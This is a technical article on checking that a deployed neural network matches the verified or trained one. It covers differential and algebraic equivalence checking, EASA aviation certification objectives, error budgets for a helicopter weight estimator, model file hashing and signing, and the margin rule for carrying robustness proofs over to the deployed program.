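It is easy to state that two networks' outputs agree within a tolerance, but hard to prove it. Alberti and colleagues asked whether the outputs of two networks with five inputs, each between 0 and 1, could differ by more than 0.125, and every tool they tried ran out of time.

For example, suppose a layer computes 2x in the original and 2.01x in the translation, for x between 0 and 1. A verifier that uses intervals gets the ranges 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.01. Subtracting them gives a range of −2 to 2.01, because the intervals don't record that both results came from the same x. The true difference is 0.01x, which is at most 0.01. More precise verifiers track some of these links but lose part of them at each nonlinear step.

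Differential verification propagates bounds on the difference between the two networks, layer by layer. In the example, the difference after the layer is between 0 and 0.01, and a following ReLU can't make it larger. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a case with two identical networks. The difference stays at exactly zero, which proves them equal, whereas separate bounds on each network would allow a nonzero difference.

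The method started with the tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff in 2020. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) combines this kind of comparison with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into smaller cases. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses the differential verifier VeryDiff to bound how far a network can deviate from the original when its activation functions are replaced by polynomials.

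According to the same paper, differential verification gives tighter bounds than standard verifiers when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights. It is therefore better suited to a translation that rounds the weights than to one that rebuilds the graph, for instance by replacing max pooling with several ReLUs. After such a rebuild, the tool has no obvious pairs of layers to compare.

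When a graph has been rebuilt, a checker can try to use algebra to turn one version into the other. Suppose one program computes 3(x + 2) and another computes 3x + 6. The rule a(b + c) = ab + ac shows that they are equal for every x, without any bounds or input set. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* describes several recent checkers that use e-graphs, data structures that store many equivalent forms of an expression at once. The paper's own tool searches for new rules during the check, because two frameworks may build the same model in ways that a fixed list of rules would not cover.

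These checkers target much larger models than the numerical methods do. TrainVerify, for example, checks whether a training program split across many processors still computes what the original does. To handle the largest language models, it works in stages and uses smaller tensors than the real ones. The user has to trust the rewriting rules, and a rule that holds for exact numbers doesn't account for rounding. Algebraic checks also don't work for quantisation, because the quantised network really does differ from the original. TTrace can handle inexact agreement because it compares intermediate results and estimates how much of a difference rounding can explain, but it provides only test evidence.

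All these methods are circular if the same faulty parser reads both versions. Suppose an optimiser mistakenly changes the stride in the earlier average pooling example from 3 to 2. A verifier with the auto_LiRPA bug would assume a stride of 2 for both versions, because the window is two wide. It would then produce a false proof that the two files compute the same function.

Two independently written parsers would make this much less likely. One could read the original and the other the translation, and both could pass their graphs to the same checker. Engineers could also give both parsers the same file and use the checker to prove the resulting graphs equal. This would test the verifier's reading of the file (v against f*) on a whole input set instead of a few points. Both parsers could still contain the same error, especially where the ONNX documentation is vague.

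### What a verified translator would cost

The alternative is to prove a translator correct once, for every model it accepts. CompCert, a C compiler, shows that this is possible for a complex program. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's correctness proofs at eight times the length of the compiler, in lines. A team that compiles onnx2c's output with CompCert doesn't have to trust the compiler, but it still has to trust onnx2c. George and colleagues cite a formally verified converter from 2025 that imports neural networks into Coq, the proof assistant that CompCert's developers used.

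A verified ONNX parser would also need maintenance, because each change to an operator's definition could require a new proof. Until recently, that would have been a good reason not to build one.

Proofs are becoming much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, that used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A program can check formal proofs, so nobody needs to read them all, but people still have to read the statements being proved.

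These proofs are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor and operating system. They establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A similar proof would be useful for an ONNX parser, which may have to read damaged or malicious files. The size limit would allow about 16 million 32-bit weights, nearly a hundred times as many as in the largest NeuroCodeBench network. But a parser that ignores a stride doesn't crash, so this kind of proof wouldn't have caught the average pooling bug.

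The assertions could also check that the parser's output is correct. A test program could load a file with the parser, build the expected graph from a formal specification, and assert that the two graphs are equal. Proving that the assertion never fails would prove the parser correct for every file up to the size limit. This would probably be much harder than proving that the parser never crashes, and it needs a formal specification of ONNX, which the SONNX group has completed for only a few operators.

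The specification is now a bigger obstacle than the proof. AI can help draft the specification, but people still have to decide whether it matches what ONNX users mean, and if they get this wrong, even a correct proof would be misleading. A project could start with the operators that one product needs. Many of the networks in this section use little more than matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, and a verified parser for those three operators seems achievable with current tools.

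## What do certification rules ask of the translated model?

Before an aircraft can fly with a neural network on board, an aviation authority has to accept the evidence that the network is safe. European guidance explicitly requires a company applying for approval to show that the model kept its required properties between the training framework and the aircraft's computer. The deployed program (r) may differ slightly from the trained model (f) if the company has set limits on the differences in advance.

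### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw aircraft software development as a V, working down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests that compare the code with the requirements. Neural networks fit this process badly because nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that code coverage, the share of code that tests have run, means little for a network. Every input exercises the whole network, so a single test can reach 100% coverage even if a convolution has the wrong stride.

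The new guidance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, a team collects data, trains the model and tests it in the training framework. In the second, engineers turn the model into software or hardware for the target computer and test it there.

```
first V     data -- training -- tests of the trained model (f)
                                      |
                                    MLMD
                                      |
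second V    implementation -- integration -- tests on the target (r)
```

The Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD) specifies the trained model completely and unambiguously, so that implementers never need to look inside the training framework. It contains the operators, their connections and the weights, but nothing that matters only during training, such as the learning rate. Valot and colleagues used an ONNX file as the MLMD, so that file defines f*. They concede that ONNX isn't precise enough yet and point to SONNX, a stricter profile under development.

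### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The most detailed requirements come from Issue 02 of the concept paper on machine learning by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which is guidance rather than law. In a briefing for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists two later proposals. One contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which respond to the EU's AI Act. The other is a new issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a further proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

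A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is writing the matching industry standard, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

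| Document | Latest step |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA's proposed specifications (NPA 2025-07) | Published for comment on November 10, 2025 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on June 3, 2026; comments closed on August 12 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for December 31, 2026 |
| Use cases and supporting information for ED-324 | Drafts, with publication planned for June 30, 2027 |

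Even if the committee keeps to this schedule, companies will have the standard for six months before they see its official examples.

EASA can already base special conditions for a single project on the concept paper's objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it had done so for several manufacturers and that the first approvals were expected by the end of 2025.

Both the concept paper and the draft standard exclude functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, which aviation assigns to assurance levels A and B. The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B. The draft also covers only supervised models that finish learning before they enter service.

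The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects instead. For example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard concentrates on how a company develops a model and gives too little attention to the deployed product. This criticism is fair for translation, because a careful process makes errors less likely, but a test of the finished program can reveal an error whichever tool introduced it.

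### EASA's objectives for each step

EASA divides its requirements into numbered objectives. Those with the prefix LM concern learning, and those with IMP concern implementation. These are the most relevant to translation:

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any optimisation after training that may change the model's behaviour, such as quantisation, and assess its effect |
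| LM-15 | Record a description of the final model |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the implementation, including tolerances for comparing its outputs with the trained model's |
| IMP-02 | Validate the description and the requirements |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, with the tools and hardware used, and validate its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no step has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
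| IMP-07 | Assess how differences between the training and target platforms may affect the model |
| IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Evaluate the implemented model's performance, stability and robustness |

IMP-04 would apply to most of the changes described in the earlier sections. A team that exports a model, folds its batch normalisation and loads it in ONNX Runtime would have to list all three steps. The loading step is easy to forget because ONNX Runtime rewrites the graph in memory and by default doesn't save a copy of the result.

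EASA lets engineers apply an optimisation in the second V only if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Otherwise, they have to take it back to the first V and test the optimised model as the trained model. EASA's examples of optimisations for the second V are fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd's method for convolutions. Both can change a network's outputs (see the section on deployed programs), so in practice the rule that applies depends on the tolerance under IMP-01. Suppose a company sets a tolerance of 0.01. A Winograd kernel that changes the outputs by 0.0001 can stay in the second V, but an 8-bit version that changes them by 0.05 has to go back to the first.

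The concept paper gives no numerical tolerance, so the company proposes its own. A loose tolerance would make the comparison easy to pass. The main safeguard against this is IMP-02, which requires the company to validate its requirements.

EASA treats robustness less consistently. For the trained model, it calls formal methods a promising way to show robustness, though it notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, meaning areas around particular inputs. For the implemented model, it expects test cases and doesn't mention formal methods. A company could therefore prove that the trained model is robust but only test the implemented one. IMP-06 can close this gap, since EASA expects formal methods or other specific techniques to be necessary there, but it covers only the properties the company has listed. An assessor should check that the list includes every property for which the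 company relies on a proof.

None of the IMP objectives mentions the copy of the model that a verifier builds (v). IMP-04 applies to "any post-training model transformation", which could include parsing by a verifier, but EASA's explanation covers only conversions for the target platform. A company could therefore follow the explanation and still rely on a proof about a network that the verifier parsed incorrectly.

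The rules for purchased models have a similar weakness. When a supplier delivers a library that already runs on the target, the buyer is exempt from IMP-01 to IMP-05, including the duty to identify each conversion, but must still verify under IMP-06 that the conversions did no harm. That would be very difficult without the original model or the supplier's records.

### Repeating the verification or carrying it over

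IMP-07 doesn't apply if the company verifies all the model's properties again on the target platform. The company can therefore either repeat the verification or argue that the earlier results still hold.

Ordinary tests are simple to repeat. Engineers run the test set on the target computer and calculate the same metrics as before. This tests the exporter, code generator and compiler together, so engineers don't have to assume that any of them is correct. It takes time if the target is slow or only a few prototypes exist.

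A formal proof is much harder to repeat, because the verifier would have to analyse the deployed program, including its rounding and maths library. Verifiers for C code can do this, but the best of them solved only a few control networks from the verification competition.

A company can try to reproduce the trained model exactly so that the earlier results carry over. If r gives the same bits as f for every input, every property of f is also a property of r. Valot and colleagues consider exact reproduction impractical in most cases, because engineers would have to work out everything the training framework does, down to the order of its additions, and repeat the work for each new version. An earlier team that attempted an exact implementation of the ACAS Xu networks found that it took a lot of work, because so many parts of the framework influence the result.

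Valot and colleagues instead allow a difference between f and r and calculate how large it may be. In their definition, an implementation preserves the model's semantics if it implements the MLMD and meets every accuracy requirement that the trained model met. This is weaker than requiring the same function, because two programs could give slightly different outputs on every input and both satisfy the definition.

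The method divides the work between two teams. The data scientists compare the trained model with the true answers and calculate the permitted difference. The implementers then check only that r stays within that difference of f. They don't need the true answers, which can be expensive to obtain. For a helicopter's weight, for example, someone has to know what the aircraft actually weighed. The implementers can run f and r on invented inputs and subtract the results, so they could test far more inputs than the data scientists did.

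The final comparison has to take place in the complete system. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checking software and hardware items one at a time cannot establish an implemented model's fidelity. For example, if a network expects pixel values between 0 and 1 but the camera software supplies values between 0 and 255, each part may pass its own tests even though the network receives the wrong numbers.

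### Four levels of detail

How close r comes to f depends on how much of the computation the MLMD fixes. Valot and colleagues distinguish four semantic levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What it specifies | Example for a sum of three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics | y = a + b + c |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens outside their range | 8-bit integers, with a rule for 127 + 1 |
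| SL2 | The order of operations, and the approximations used for functions such as exp | (a + b) + c |
| SL3 | How the hardware executes them | The registers, the arithmetic units and the rounding rule |

The compiler strongly affects SL3. Some processors keep extra digits while a number is in a register, the processor's fastest storage, and round it when the program moves it to memory. If the compiler runs out of registers, it moves some numbers to memory early. A change in one part of a program can therefore alter the rounding in another part whose source code hasn't changed.

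A model in its training framework has all four levels, because running it there requires a specific order of operations and a processor. The ONNX file keeps much less. Valot and colleagues place it roughly at SL0, because it records number formats but not what happens when a result is out of range. The code generator and the compiler determine the rest.

A higher level of agreement leaves a smaller difference between f and r but is harder to achieve. At SL3, the strictest level, Valot and colleagues require identical outputs only on the test samples, which doesn't guarantee that f and r are the same function.

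### Calculating an error budget

Suppose t(x) is the true answer for input x, and the designer accepts an error of at most R. The error of the deployed program can't be larger than the trained model's error plus the difference between the two:

|t(x) − r(x)| ≤ |t(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − r(x)|.

Let E be the trained model's largest error on the test samples and ε the largest difference between f and r on the same samples. The deployed program's largest error is then at most E + ε. It stays within R if

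ε ≤ R − E.

For the helicopter weight estimator that Valot and colleagues tested, R is 1.0 and E is 0.55, so the implementation may differ by up to 0.45. (They give 0.44, presumably because they rounded E.) A more accurate model allows a larger implementation error.

The calculation for the mean absolute error is the same. The limit is 0.07 and the trained model's value is 0.053, which leaves 0.017. Each requirement produces its own limit on ε, and the implementation has to meet the smallest.

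For the weight estimator, the smallest limit comes from R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the model explains. R² depends on squared errors. If the trained model's error on one sample is d and the implementation adds e, the squared error changes from d² to

(d + e)² = d² + 2de + e².

Valot and colleagues bound the average of the middle term using the model's bias, which is its average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. This bound is too small. Suppose the trained model's errors on two samples are +0.05 and −0.05, so the bias is zero, and the implementation adds +0.01 and −0.01. The errors grow to +0.06 and −0.06, and the mean squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036, but the formula gives a maximum of 0.0026. The formula is correct if the implementation shifts every output by the same amount, but rounding doesn't do this.

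A safe bound uses the mean absolute error, which doesn't let errors cancel. The paper's figures are enough to recalculate the limit. The trained model has an R² of 0.841 and the requirement is 0.83, so R² may fall by 0.011. The variance of the true answers is about 0.031, so the mean squared error may rise by 0.011 × 0.031, or about 0.00035. The two bounds then give:

| Bound on the middle term | Condition | Largest ε |
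|---|---|---|
| Bias, 0.017 | ε² + 2 × 0.017ε ≤ 0.00035 | 0.008 |
| Mean absolute error, 0.053 | ε² + 2 × 0.053ε ≤ 0.00035 | 0.003 |

The published limit of 0.008 is therefore more than twice the safe one. This discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's main result, because the program on the target computer is far below both limits.

The method also works for classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels 970 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the requirement is 960. The implementation may mislabel up to 10 of those 970 images. By the margin condition from the opening section, an image is at risk if the score of its correct label exceeds the next-highest score by no more than 2ε. Engineers try different values of ε and keep the largest one that puts at most 10 correctly labelled images at risk.

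For object detectors, ε is the distance by which the corners of a predicted box may move. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 and the predicted box is 9 by 9, lies inside it and shares one corner, so the overlap is 81%. If the opposite corner can move inwards by 0.5 in each direction, the predicted box may shrink to 8.5 by 8.5 and the overlap to about 72%. The detection would then fail a requirement of at least 75% overlap.

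### The helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues applied the method to two models from Airbus Helicopters. The first estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. It takes 20 measurements at each of 16 time steps and passes them through three bidirectional LSTM layers and one ordinary layer. The team trained it in Keras with 32-bit numbers. The target was the T1042, an embedded processor from NXP.

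Valot and colleagues always had to adjust exported ONNX files before the code generators could use them, because each generator supports only some operators and settings. None of the generators they considered supported the LSTM operator, so they rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, which then generated the C code.

They ran further versions on an ordinary Intel server, using an ONNX runtime they had written to test other number formats. The table compares each version with the trained model on 4,288 test samples. The last column uses the recalculated limit.

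| Number format | Computer | Largest difference | Limit 0.008 | Limit 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Server | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass | Pass |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass | Pass |
| 32-bit floating point (SCADE) | T1042 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | Pass | Pass |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Pass | Pass |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Pass | Pass |
| float16 | Server | 0.003 | Pass | Borderline |
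| bfloat16 | Server | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | Fail | Fail |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 | Fail | Fail |

On the target, the largest difference is over 11,000 times smaller than the published limit and over 4,000 times smaller than the recalculated one. This is strong evidence that the manual rebuild contains no gross mistake. There are many ways to connect three LSTM layers wrongly, and such an error would almost certainly change some of the 4,288 outputs by more than a millionth.

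The 64-bit version is hardly any closer to the trained model f than the 32-bit versions are. It calculates more accurately, but the test measures how closely each version matches f, which has 32-bit rounding errors of its own.

The second model estimates the loads on an aircraft and has three ordinary layers with ReLU. Two code generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, could handle it after adjustments to the file. On the T1042, the programs they generated stayed within 7 × 10⁻⁷ of the trained model over 2,000 samples, where the limit was 0.015. The paper marks the bfloat16 and 14-bit versions as failures although their printed differences, 0.01, are below that limit, possibly because the printed figures are rounded. If the limit is calculated from the mean absolute error instead of the bias, it falls to about 0.003 here too, and both versions clearly fail.

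These results provide little evidence about faster implementations. Valot and colleagues ran only 32-bit programs on the T1042 and switched off the compiler's optimisations. A company that turns them on for more speed would have to repeat the comparison.

### Test samples and proofs

The largest difference in the experiment was measured only on the test samples, and another input could exceed it. If the 4,288 samples were independent and typical of real flights, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.07% of inputs exceed the limit. At that rate, an estimator that ran once a second could still exceed the limit two or three times an hour. Successive measurements from one flight resemble each other, so the evidence is probably weaker than this.

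Valot and colleagues recognise the problem, explaining that they used the test set for simplicity. They suggest that later work might prove the limit, or add a maximum probability of exceeding it to the MLMD. They also say that IMP-08, which evaluates the implemented model on the test set, may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation. Data scientists choose a test set to represent normal use, but an implementer would prefer inputs that cause overflow or cancellation, or exercise a rarely used branch.

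A second limitation, which matters more for formal verification, is that all the requirements in the experiment except the one on the largest error are averages over the test set. An average can stay within its limit while individual answers get worse. The classifier in the earlier example is allowed to misclassify 10 more of its 1,000 images. If a verifier has proved local robustness around one of those images, the implementation still passes the accuracy test, but the proved property doesn't hold for the deployed program.

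Preserving a proof can also require a much smaller limit on score differences than preserving an average. Suppose a verifier has proved that the right label leads by at least 0.01 everywhere in a region. By the margin condition, the proof carries over to the deployed model if each of its scores differs from the verified model's by less than 0.005. A team that took its limit of 0.008 from an average would accept an implementation whose lead could be as low as 0.01 − 2 × 0.008 = −0.006, and which could therefore choose a wrong label. The team can avoid this by adding the proven lead to its requirements, but it then needs a bound on the difference that holds throughout the region, which test samples can't provide.

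## How can an assessor show that the verified network is the deployed one?

An assessor who wants to connect a verdict with a product has to answer two questions. The first is whether the verifier and the product started from the same file, which a computer can check quickly. The second is whether two versions of the network, such as a verifier's internal graph and a compiled C program, compute the same function closely enough for a proof about one to hold for the other. No single test answers the second question, so the assessor needs evidence for each translation step.

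### Comparing files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the verifier's ONNX file and the product's ONNX file have the same hash, they are the same file for all practical purposes. This rules out simple mix-ups, such as shipping a network that someone retrained after verification.

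The comparison has to include every file that belongs to the model. If the weights are in a separate file, the ONNX file records only where each block of weights starts and how long it is. Retraining changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so the ONNX file can stay identical. An assessor who hashed only that file would see a match even if every weight had changed.

ONNX's *External Data* describes an optional SHA-1 checksum that could expose such a swap, but the loading code in ONNX's own Python library accepts a checksum without ever comparing it with the weights. The saving code doesn't write one, so loading the full model and saving it again removes any checksum an engineer added by hand. The defences in ONNX's *External Data Security* are meant to stop a malicious model from reading private files or using up the computer's memory, and a substitute weight file with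 the right name and size passes all of them.

But a different hash doesn't prove that the function has changed. ONNX files are encoded in Protobuf, which can store the same content in more than one way. Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* warns that the bytes may change after a library update or when the same program is built with different settings. An engineer who opens a model and saves it again without editing it may therefore get a new hash.

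The simplest solution is to hash the file after the last edit and then only copy it. If a team has to save the file again, it can hash the model's content instead of the file's bytes. Protobuf's documentation recommends writing a function for this that names every field it includes. For an ONNX model, these would be the operators, attributes, connections, weights and opset. But if the programmer forgets the attributes, two networks that differ only in their strides will get the same hash.

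### Signatures and build records

A list of hashes is useful only if the assessor knows that nobody has altered it. A digital signature provides this assurance. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing all the files of a model together. The format lists each file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. According to the package page *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. The format accepts any type of file, so a team can add its VNN-LIB properties and preprocessing code to the list.

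A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is correct or harmless. A supplier could validly sign one of the networks that Szász and colleagues built to fail in certain environments.

Hashes also can't link an ONNX file to a product that doesn't contain it. If a code generator turns the model into C and a compiler turns the C into firmware, all three files have different hashes. A build record connects them. SLSA, a framework for securing the way software is built, defines a format for such records. In simplified form, a record for the code generation step might look like this:

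```
output         classifier.c       sha256 b7...
build type     ONNX to C
dependencies   classifier.onnx    sha256 a1...
               onnx2c             git commit 9d...
               settings.cfg       sha256 4e...
builder        company build server
```

The record for the next step lists classifier.c as a dependency, with the same hash, and the firmware as the output. An assessor can trace the firmware back to the ONNX file by matching the hashes. SLSA recommends keeping settings such as compiler flags in a file instead of typing them in, so that one hash covers them too.

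The assessor has to trust the build server that writes the record. The record's list of dependencies may also be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a "best effort", at least up to its Build Level 3. For example, if an export script downloads a weight file, the record should include that file but may not. SLSA warns that work on a developer's computer is hard to secure, which would apply to a model exported on an engineer's laptop.

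### What belongs in the record

To repeat a verification, or to find out what a verdict covers, an assessor needs all of the following:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model file and all external weight files | The proof and the product use different weights |
| Opset and VNN-LIB version | Someone interprets an operator or a property by the wrong rules |
| Exporter, with version and settings | Nobody can tell which known bugs may affect the file |
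| Graph rewrites, with tool, version and level | An approximation passes for an exact rewrite |
| Verifier, with version and options | The verdict may come from a version with a known bug |
| Property file, and the command that paired it with the model | The verdict is about another network or another property |
| Input preprocessing | The product feeds the network numbers outside the verified set |
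| Runtime or code generator, compiler settings, hardware and batch size | Test results come from a different deployed program |

Roy and colleagues note that verification reports sometimes omit the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions. The model file contains the opset version and a VNN-LIB 2.0 query includes its own version, so the hashes of those two files fix both versions. Neither file identifies the verifier's version.

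An assessor needs to know the settings of any tool that rewrote the network, as well as the tool's name. The graph cleaner in Aidge, for example, has three levels. The first two are meant to preserve the network's results, and the third allows approximations. If a team records only that it "cleaned the model with Aidge", an assessor can't tell whether the results were supposed to stay the same.

Batch size, the number of inputs that a program processes together, can change a network's accuracy. Szász and colleagues ran one of their altered networks in PyTorch on a graphics processor and got an accuracy of 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten. The file, the software and the type of processor were the same in both runs. The batch size changed the order of the additions, which switched the hidden fault on or off.

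Matching hashes can't rule out a parser error either. The verifiers affected by auto_LiRPA's stride bug had received the correct file with the correct hash. To detect an error like this, the assessor has to compare what the tools compute.

### From the trained model to the ONNX file

To check the first link, between f and f*, engineers run the trained model and the exported file on the same inputs and compare the outputs. PyTorch's built-in check reports the largest difference and also histograms of the differences, which help distinguish rounding from a real fault. Rounding tends to produce tiny differences in most values, while an image-padding error produces large differences near the edges and almost none elsewhere.

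The assessor should ask for the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, because a "pass" depends on the tolerance. By default, the older check in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.onnx.verification* accepts a relative difference of 10⁻³ plus an absolute difference of 10⁻⁷. A score of 10 could change by about 0.01 and still pass. That may be acceptable for a photo app, but it is too much if a proof depends on one score exceeding another by only 0.01.

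The test set should include real inputs, preprocessed as in the product, and points at the edges of the verified region. In the forum thread *ONNX vs Torch Output Mismatch*, a user reports that an exported network matched the original on zeros, ones and random numbers, but not on real data with a wider range of values. The tolerance was strict and the network ran on a graphics processor, so the cause may have been ordinary rounding, but tests on artificial inputs alone would have missed the difference.

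If the product runs the ONNX file or code generated from it, the proof doesn't depend on this link, but the team still relies on the link when it applies the accuracy it measured in the training framework to the product.

### From the ONNX file to the verifier

Engineers can test the second link, between f* and v, by evaluating single inputs with the verifier's own model. Marabou has functions that evaluate a network with both its own solver and ONNX and report the difference. Julian's *ONNX Example* applies this test to a small convolutional network and requires the results to agree within 10⁻⁶.

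Julian's test input consists entirely of ones. This works as a demonstration but is a poor choice for an assessor, because rearranging the entries has no effect, so a parser that confused rows with columns would pass. An input whose entries are all different takes no more work to test and would probably reveal the mistake.

Comparing only the final outputs can also miss errors that a later layer hides. The neuron from the opening section computes 2a − b − 1.5. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the result is −1.9, or −0.4 if a parser drops the bias. A ReLU turns both numbers into zero. A layer-by-layer comparison finds the error because it includes the values before the ReLU.

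Aidge includes a tool that compares its imported graph with ONNX Runtime in this way and marks layers that exist in only one of the two. Its summary gives the average error, which can be small even when a few values are badly wrong. An error of 0.5 in one of 10,000 values gives an average of 0.00005, so the assessor should also look at the largest error. Aidge can also pass operators it doesn't support to ONNX Runtime, and for those operators the tool would only be comparing ONNX Runtime with itself.

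Some tools can write their internal representation back to an ONNX file. CAISAR has a function that does this and adds a note to each file saying it came from CAISAR's internal representation. Engineers can run the new file and the original in ONNX Runtime and compare their outputs. For a small network, they can also compare the two graphs node by node and weight by weight. This check is stronger than a test, because identical graphs define the same function for every input.

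With this method, errors in the import and export code can cancel out. For example, if both swap the left and bottom padding, the new file matches the original although the graph inside the verifier is wrong. The method also tests only how the verifier stores the network, not how it computes bounds. The auto_LiRPA error was in the bounding code, so an exported graph could have contained the right stride while the verifier used the wrong one. Checking single inputs against the verifier's bounds would have found that error.

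If the verifier disagrees with ONNX Runtime, a second, independently written parser helps show which is wrong. Engineers can use ONNX's reference implementation for this. According to the ONNX source code, this implementation may still differ from the specification, which prevails if it does. Even when two of the three results agree, engineers therefore still need to check the operator's specification to decide which result is correct.

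An assessor can also review the translation by listing every operator and attribute in the file and checking how the verifier's code handles each one. This is slow for a large transformer but feasible for a network with three or four types of operator. Valot and colleagues consider such a review one of three ways to trust a translated model. The other two are to use a translator that has passed aviation's formal qualification process, or one with enough experience in service.

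### From the verifier to the product

The last link connects the verified network v to the deployed program r. Engineers can compare their outputs on the same inputs, provided that r runs on the real hardware with the final compiler settings. They can also replay any counterexamples in the product, though there are none to replay when the verdict is "holds".

If the outputs differ too much, layer-by-layer tools can find where the difference begins. ONNX's compiler project, onnx-mlir, provides a script that compares a compiled model with a reference in this way. The script can also compare two versions of a model compiled with different settings. If changing only the optimisation level changes the results, the cause is probably in the compiler rather than in the reading of the ONNX file.

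The comparison should start from raw data, such as the camera image, so that it also tests the preprocessing. Preprocessing can round an input to a value just outside the verified region. Verifying a slightly larger region covers these rounded values.

### The transfer rule

Once the assessor has a limit on the difference between v and r, the margin condition from the opening section shows whether a robustness proof carries over. The condition has a short proof. Let c be the correct class and j any other class. Suppose that, for every input x in a region,

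- v keeps the correct class ahead by at least m, so v_c(x) − v_j(x) ≥ m
- every output of r is within ε of the same output of v.

The second condition gives

r_c(x) ≥ v_c(x) − ε and r_j(x) ≤ v_j(x) + ε.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

r_c(x) − r_j(x) ≥ v_c(x) − v_j(x) − 2ε ≥ m − 2ε.

This holds for every x in the region and every other class j. So if m is greater than 2ε, the deployed program gives the right label throughout the region.

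Two differences that Valot and colleagues measured on their helicopter weight estimator show how much ε matters. For a proven lead of m = 0.05:

| Version | ε | m − 2ε | Does the proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0499986 | Yes |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | −0.01 | Not by this rule |

The figures are only an illustration, because the estimator isn't a classifier and the differences come from test samples. A negative result also doesn't mean that the deployed program is wrong, because the rule has to allow for the worst combination of changes in the scores. Suppose the scores in v are 0.52 and 0.47. If the first falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.03, they become 0.49 and 0.50, and the label changes. If both rise by 0.03, the lead stays at 0.05 and the label doesn't change.

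Bounding the change in the lead directly may give a better result. If the lead changes by at most η, the lead in r is at least m − η. When rounding or quantisation moves the scores in the same direction, η can be much smaller than 2ε.

An ordinary robustness query gives no value for m, so the engineer has to ask for one. For a network with three classes, of which the first is correct, a VNN-LIB 2.0 query can describe the failure as follows:

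```
(assert (or (< (- Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) 0.05)
            (< (- Y[0,0] Y[0,2]) 0.05)))
```

If the verifier finds no such input, the correct class leads by at least 0.05 everywhere in the region. The engineer can repeat the query with larger margins until the property fails or the verifier runs out of time.

### What samples can show

The rule requires ε to hold for every input in the region, but a comparison covers only the inputs that someone ran. Statistics can narrow the gap without closing it. Suppose a fraction p of all inputs exceeds the limit ε. The probability that n independent samples include none of them is

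(1 − p)^n.

For n = 2,000 and p = 0.0015, this is about 0.05. If none of 2,000 samples exceeds the limit, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of inputs exceed it. The 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. The same calculation works if the team set no limit in advance and uses the largest difference it observed.

To lower the 0.15% figure to one in a million, the team would need about 3 million samples, which would take about three and a half days on the target computer at a tenth of a second each. If the model description states a maximum probability, as Valot and colleagues suggest, the implementers can work out how many samples to run.

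The samples also have to come from the inputs the claim covers. A result for typical flights doesn't apply to a robustness region, which also contains images that a camera is unlikely to record.

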